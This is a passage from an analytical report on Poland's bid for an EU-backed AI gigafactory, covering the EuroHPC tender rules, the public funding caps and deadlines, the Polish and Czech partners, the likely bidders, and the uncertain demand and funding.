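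A "mixture of experts" design, which many large models use, could reduce that a lot. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule then counts only those. With a tenth of its parameters active, a 400-billion-parameter model would take about two months to train on the enlarged Helios. Poland could technically do this, but it would still have to close its largest public AI machine to other users for that time, and the developers would need far more text than PLLuM had.

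Poland has joined a European project that could share this burden. On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. If Poland contributes computing time from its own machines, Helios and later Gaia would be the obvious candidates, and EFAI would then compete with PLGrid's users for GPU-hours.

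## What would a Polish AI gigafactory be, and how far have the bids come?

A Polish AI gigafactory would be a privately built and operated computing centre with at least the processing power of 75,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, roughly 60 times that of the enlarged Helios. PIAST and Gaia would remain the smaller tier, for pilot projects and start-ups. As of early December 2026, the gigafactory is only a proposal. The government has promised to buy €100 million of computing services from a gigafactory, and in September a deputy minister knew of three Polish consortia preparing bids. Bids are due by 4 February 2027.

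### How the tender works

The EU will not pay to build the gigafactories. Under Regulation 2026/150, the EU law behind the programme, EuroHPC and the member states could either pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy an equivalent amount of computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The law came into force on 20 January 2026. The tender, which EuroHPC opened on 30 July, uses only the promise to buy.

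Companies and investors form a consortium or joint company, which chooses the site, designs the centre and raises all the money. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs a framework contract with each winner, followed by "specific contracts" that fix how much the public side will buy. According to preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), the winner has up to 18 months to start phase 1, a smaller version of the centre, and up to 12 months more to expand it to full size for phase 2.

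The public buyers purchase services for 60 months in each phase and pay every quarter for what the centre has already delivered. A consortium that never finishes building therefore receives no payment. At the start, a consortium gets a promise of future income, which it can show to banks and investors.

The tender has two lots. The figures below come from gov.pl's *Polska Gigafabryka AI* (2026), a presentation by the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

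| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1, H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2, H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Public purchases per project, phase 1 | €200 million | €400 million |
| Public purchases per project, phase 2 | €800 million | €1.6 billion |
| Total per project | €1 billion | €2 billion |

Each country can back only one lot, and Poland has chosen Lot 1. Even the smaller size is very large by European standards. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory machine, at about 24,000 H100 equivalents.

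EuroHPC expects bidders to install chips newer than the H100. It gives each type of chip a performance score, so fewer, faster chips can meet the minimum. About 30,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs would equal 75,000 H100s on the 8-bit performance figures used for Gaia's 10 exaflops, though EuroHPC's own scores may differ.

A gigafactory can occupy one site, several sites in one country, or sites in several countries. At least one site has to reach full size. The Polish ministry assumes this main site would be in Poland.

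### Who can bid, and how EuroHPC chooses

The tender requires every bid to have a coordinator that is based in the EU and controlled by EU owners. The coordinator has to lead the project, not just administer it. Companies from outside the EU can join as partners or subcontractors if their country is on EuroHPC's list, which includes OECD members. All the centre's data has to stay in the EU.

The consortium as a whole must also show that, in the last three years, it has built and operated AI infrastructure with an electrical load of at least 5 megawatts and earned at least €5 million from selling AI infrastructure services to a range of customers.

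The sources differ on the financial test. EuroHPC's June slides list an average turnover above €200 million a year over three years, while the ministry's slides list €200 million as the total for all three years. EuroHPC's version, which is three times as strict, is more likely to be correct because EuroHPC runs the tender.

EuroHPC then ranks the bids that pass. One part of the score covers technical quality, the likely effect on European AI, and whether the business plan is sound. Another covers size and the range of services, from bare machines to finished AI models and document processing, with more points for larger bids and wider ranges. The last part is price per chip-hour, adjusted for the chip's performance, and the bid with the lowest adjusted price gets full points. In June EuroHPC had not decided how much each part would count.

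### What the public money would buy

The EU and the member states each pay half of the purchases, which comes to €100 million each in phase 1 of a Lot 1 project. Poland's €100 million therefore covers the national half of phase 1 but none of phase 2, for which Poland or its partners would have to find another €400 million.

Polish reports also mention a government commitment of PLN 400 million, which is almost certainly the same money as the €100 million. PAP's *Poland signs AI gigafactory agreement under EU program, official says* converts PLN 400 million to €92.56 million, and at that rate €100 million is about PLN 432 million. That fits with Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026), which describes the support as "over" PLN 400 million.

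Public purchases from one gigafactory cannot exceed 34 percent of the investment in its IT equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a consortium would have to invest about €2.9 billion in that equipment. Phase 1 alone would require about €590 million.

A centre of the minimum size might not cost that much. Gaia's budget is roughly €23,000 per H100 equivalent, including servers, networking and storage. At that price, the 25,000 H100 equivalents of phase 1 would cost €575 million, and 34 percent of that is €196 million, almost exactly the sum on offer. But 75,000 would cost only about €1.7 billion, which would limit total purchases to around €590 million. To get the full €1 billion, the consortium would have to build well above the minimum size or pay more for its chips. This is a rough estimate, because Gaia has no supplier yet and nobody knows what chips will cost in 2029.

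The cap also seems to have led to a misleading claim about capacity. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital affairs minister, said that Poland and the EU would "each buy 17% of the power" (Notes from Poland, 2026). The 17% in the rules is a share of the equipment's cost, and it would buy the same share of computing time only if that time were priced very low.

In phase 1, 25,000 H100s running for five years would supply about 1.1 billion GPU-hours. If €200 million bought 34 percent of those hours, the price would be about 54 cents an hour. That would only just cover the equipment, assuming it was never idle, and would leave nothing for electricity, the building, staff or profit. At twice the price, Poland's €100 million would buy about 8.5 percent of phase 1, equal to about 2,100 H100s running continuously for five years. That is slightly less than all of Gaia.

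### From the Baltic proposal to the Czech memorandum

Poland first planned a gigafactory that the state would organise with its neighbours. The European Commission announced the programme in February 2025 and invited informal proposals in April. On 20 June the Polish ministry submitted one for a "Baltic AI Gigafactory" with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia.

Standerski described the plan that August in XYZ.pl's interview *Poland's AI future*. The Commission had received 76 proposals. He thought about 30 were serious and that about 15 projects would remain once overlapping ones merged. With around six places available at the time, he agreed that Poland's chances were close to one in two.

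The ministry then invited organisations to join, and 275 applied in two weeks, including 148 from Poland and 72 from Lithuania. The applications showed broad interest but little about funding, because the ministry had not yet asked anyone how much they would invest. Standerski wanted the partners to own the centre in proportion to their contributions. He also said he wanted to build a smaller version even if the EU refused to support it.

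The 2026 tender gave governments a smaller role and left the main decisions to private consortia. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* tells member states not to discuss future bids with particular consortia. The Polish ministry can say how much computing it will buy, but it can't choose the consortium. Standerski said the government would not choose the site either, although it had identified ten suitable locations.

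The cabinet adopted a resolution on 14 July 2026 allowing Poland to take part, as Do Rzeczy's *Gigafabryka AI w Polsce?* (2026) reported that day. Standerski then signed the Joint Procurement Agreement, under which EuroHPC buys on behalf of the participating countries. The Polish press reported the signature on 28 July, the day EuroHPC published Poland's commitment letter.

Lithuania had by then promised to buy computing time from a Polish gigafactory, without asking Poland to buy anything in return. The arrangement with Czechia is meant to be reciprocal. The two governments signed a memorandum on gigafactories at a summit in Prague on 3 September, according to Money.pl's *Chcą gigafabryki AI. Polska działa z Czechami* (2026). Pb.pl's *Minister cyfryzacji* (2026) reported that six days later the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the Czechs Poland's trusted partner in the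 project.

The Polish-Czech memorandum is only an agreement to cooperate, and any project still has to win the tender, although the headline of wPolityce.pl's *Powstanie polsko-czeska gigafabryka AI. Jest porozumienie* (2026) was that a joint gigafactory "will be built".

Foreign partners could help cover the missing €400 million for phase 2, but neither Lithuania nor Czechia appears to have announced an amount. A joint project would also have to share the EU's money. Under the June rules, the EU would split its purchases equally between Poland and Czechia if each had a full-size site. If the Czech site were smaller, its share would be proportional to its chips.

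### The Polish bidders

Standerski mentioned the three Polish consortia on the day of the Czech memorandum, but no official list of them appears to be public. Of the bidders, DL Invest Group, a Polish property company, has the most visible plans. It wants to build "DL AI Gigafactory Poland" in Silesia, the industrial region around Katowice.

DL Invest's research partner is the Silesian University of Technology, according to netTG.pl's *Gigafabryka AI na Śląsku* (2026). The university is helping to prepare the bid and would later coordinate cooperation with other universities. Its rector, Marek Pawełczyk, says the regional authorities strongly support the project. To meet the tender's requirements, the consortium will also need a member with experience of running large AI systems.

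Poznań, where PIAST is based, is another candidate, together with the data-centre company Beyond.pl. DL Invest and the Poznań group are probably two of Standerski's three consortia, but the third is unclear.

Any gigafactory will need a lot of electricity. At the power used per superchip in Helios's original GPU partition, 75,000 superchips would draw about 54 megawatts, before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, but AI training may load them more heavily.

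It is not yet clear how the bidders would secure that supply. In 2025 Standerski said the site needed a strong grid and good telecommunications from the start, and that such grids already existed near leading research centres. He had doubts about Bełchatów, which has a huge lignite power station, because the area's future is uncertain. Pomerania, where Poland plans a nuclear power plant, would be attractive, but the gigafactory should be ready long before the plant.

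### The moving deadline

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for contracts of this size often submit in the last few days.

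A second extension applies only to Lot 1, which includes Poland. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), moving the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 and keeping the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December. It said member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. It also cancelled every draft and bid already in the system, for technical reasons, so anyone who had filed early has to file again.

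EuroHPC does not appear to have published a list of bidders for either lot. A list for Lot 2 would not settle anything about Poland, whose bidders still have two months to apply.

The June slides allow about seven weeks between the deadline and the choice of winners. On that schedule, EuroHPC would choose the Lot 1 projects in late March 2027 and sign contracts in the spring, and phase 1 would have to start by about autumn 2028. That still fits the ministry's plan to buy services from 2028, but leaves only a few months for delays. Under the slides' rules, governments would now have to make their financial commitments binding by 24 December 2026, six weeks before the deadline.

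### Is there enough demand?

The public purchases cover at most about a third of the investment, so a consortium has to find other customers for most of its capacity. Open Future doubts that European customers will need that much at first. It points out that the tender lets very large cloud companies, including American ones, act as "anchor customers" and run their part of the centre outside the programme's sovereignty rules. The companies best able to fill a gigafactory may therefore be the ones the EU wants to depend on less.

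Open Future also argues that by paying for very large centres before the customers exist, the EU is pushing European AI towards the kind of development that needs such centres, rather than simply responding to demand.

To limit the risk, EuroHPC requires bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. Those that rely on a few big customers also need a plan with deadlines for attracting more European ones. Standerski says that companies' interest is "enormous" and that the centre will have sold part of its capacity from the first day. But that part is the public purchase, so it is little evidence of demand for the rest.

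In the 2025 interview he gave a better argument, that a gigafactory could train dozens of models, including ones for satellite images and biochemistry. Language models like today's PLLuM and Bielik would not use its full capacity, since 75,000 H100s could in principle repeat all of PLLuM's main training runs in under two hours. Demand would have to come from much larger models or from companies running finished models for millions of users. Such demand may well grow by 2028, but the Polish consortia have not yet shown publicly that they have these customers.

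### How firm is the money?

Stan (2026) objects in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion to a programme advertised at €30 billion. The €1 billion figure is right and equals the EU's half of phase 1 for all seven projects. Another €4 billion for phase 2 depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

The ministry's slides overstate the public money for phase 1. They divide the €10 billion of planned purchases into €4 billion for phase 1 and €6 billion for phase 2, but the amounts per project in the same table add up to €2 billion and €8 billion. So four fifths of the public money, the phase 2 share, is still uncertain.

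EuroHPC says that most of the funding will come from the next budget, but argues that the guaranteed purchases reduce investors' risk enough to attract more than €20 billion of private money. The reliance on the next budget is a problem for a Polish consortium, which has to convince investors to finance a full-size centre while only €200 million of public purchases is reasonably firm.

The cost is uncertain too. The Commission estimates at least €4 to €5 billion per gigafactory, while the Polish ministry uses €3 billion. Standerski called the Polish figure preliminary in 2025 and said it would depend on private contributions, but it was still in the ministry's slides in July 2026. The €3 billion is close to the €2.9 billion of IT investment needed for the full public purchases, so it may leave out the building and power supply. If the Commission is right, the full €1 billion would cover 20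 to 25 percent of the total cost rather than a third.

### European computers with American chips

Stan also objects that the chips will be American. The Commission does not dispute this for the near future. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Bidders can buy chips from Europe or "like-minded" countries. EuroHPC encourages them to consider European chips, especially in phase 2, if those are competitive by then.

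In the tender, "sovereignty" mainly means control over the centre and its data. European owners have to be in charge, and foreign courts and security agencies should have no access. The Polish ministry likewise claims only that a gigafactory would make the region independent of data centres outside Europe.

A Polish gigafactory could achieve that and still depend on the United States for its equipment. According to the June slides, operators who buy American processors must comply with any restrictions the US government places on their use. The US government could therefore influence who uses a Polish gigafactory, and for what, even if the owners were European and all the data stayed in Poland.
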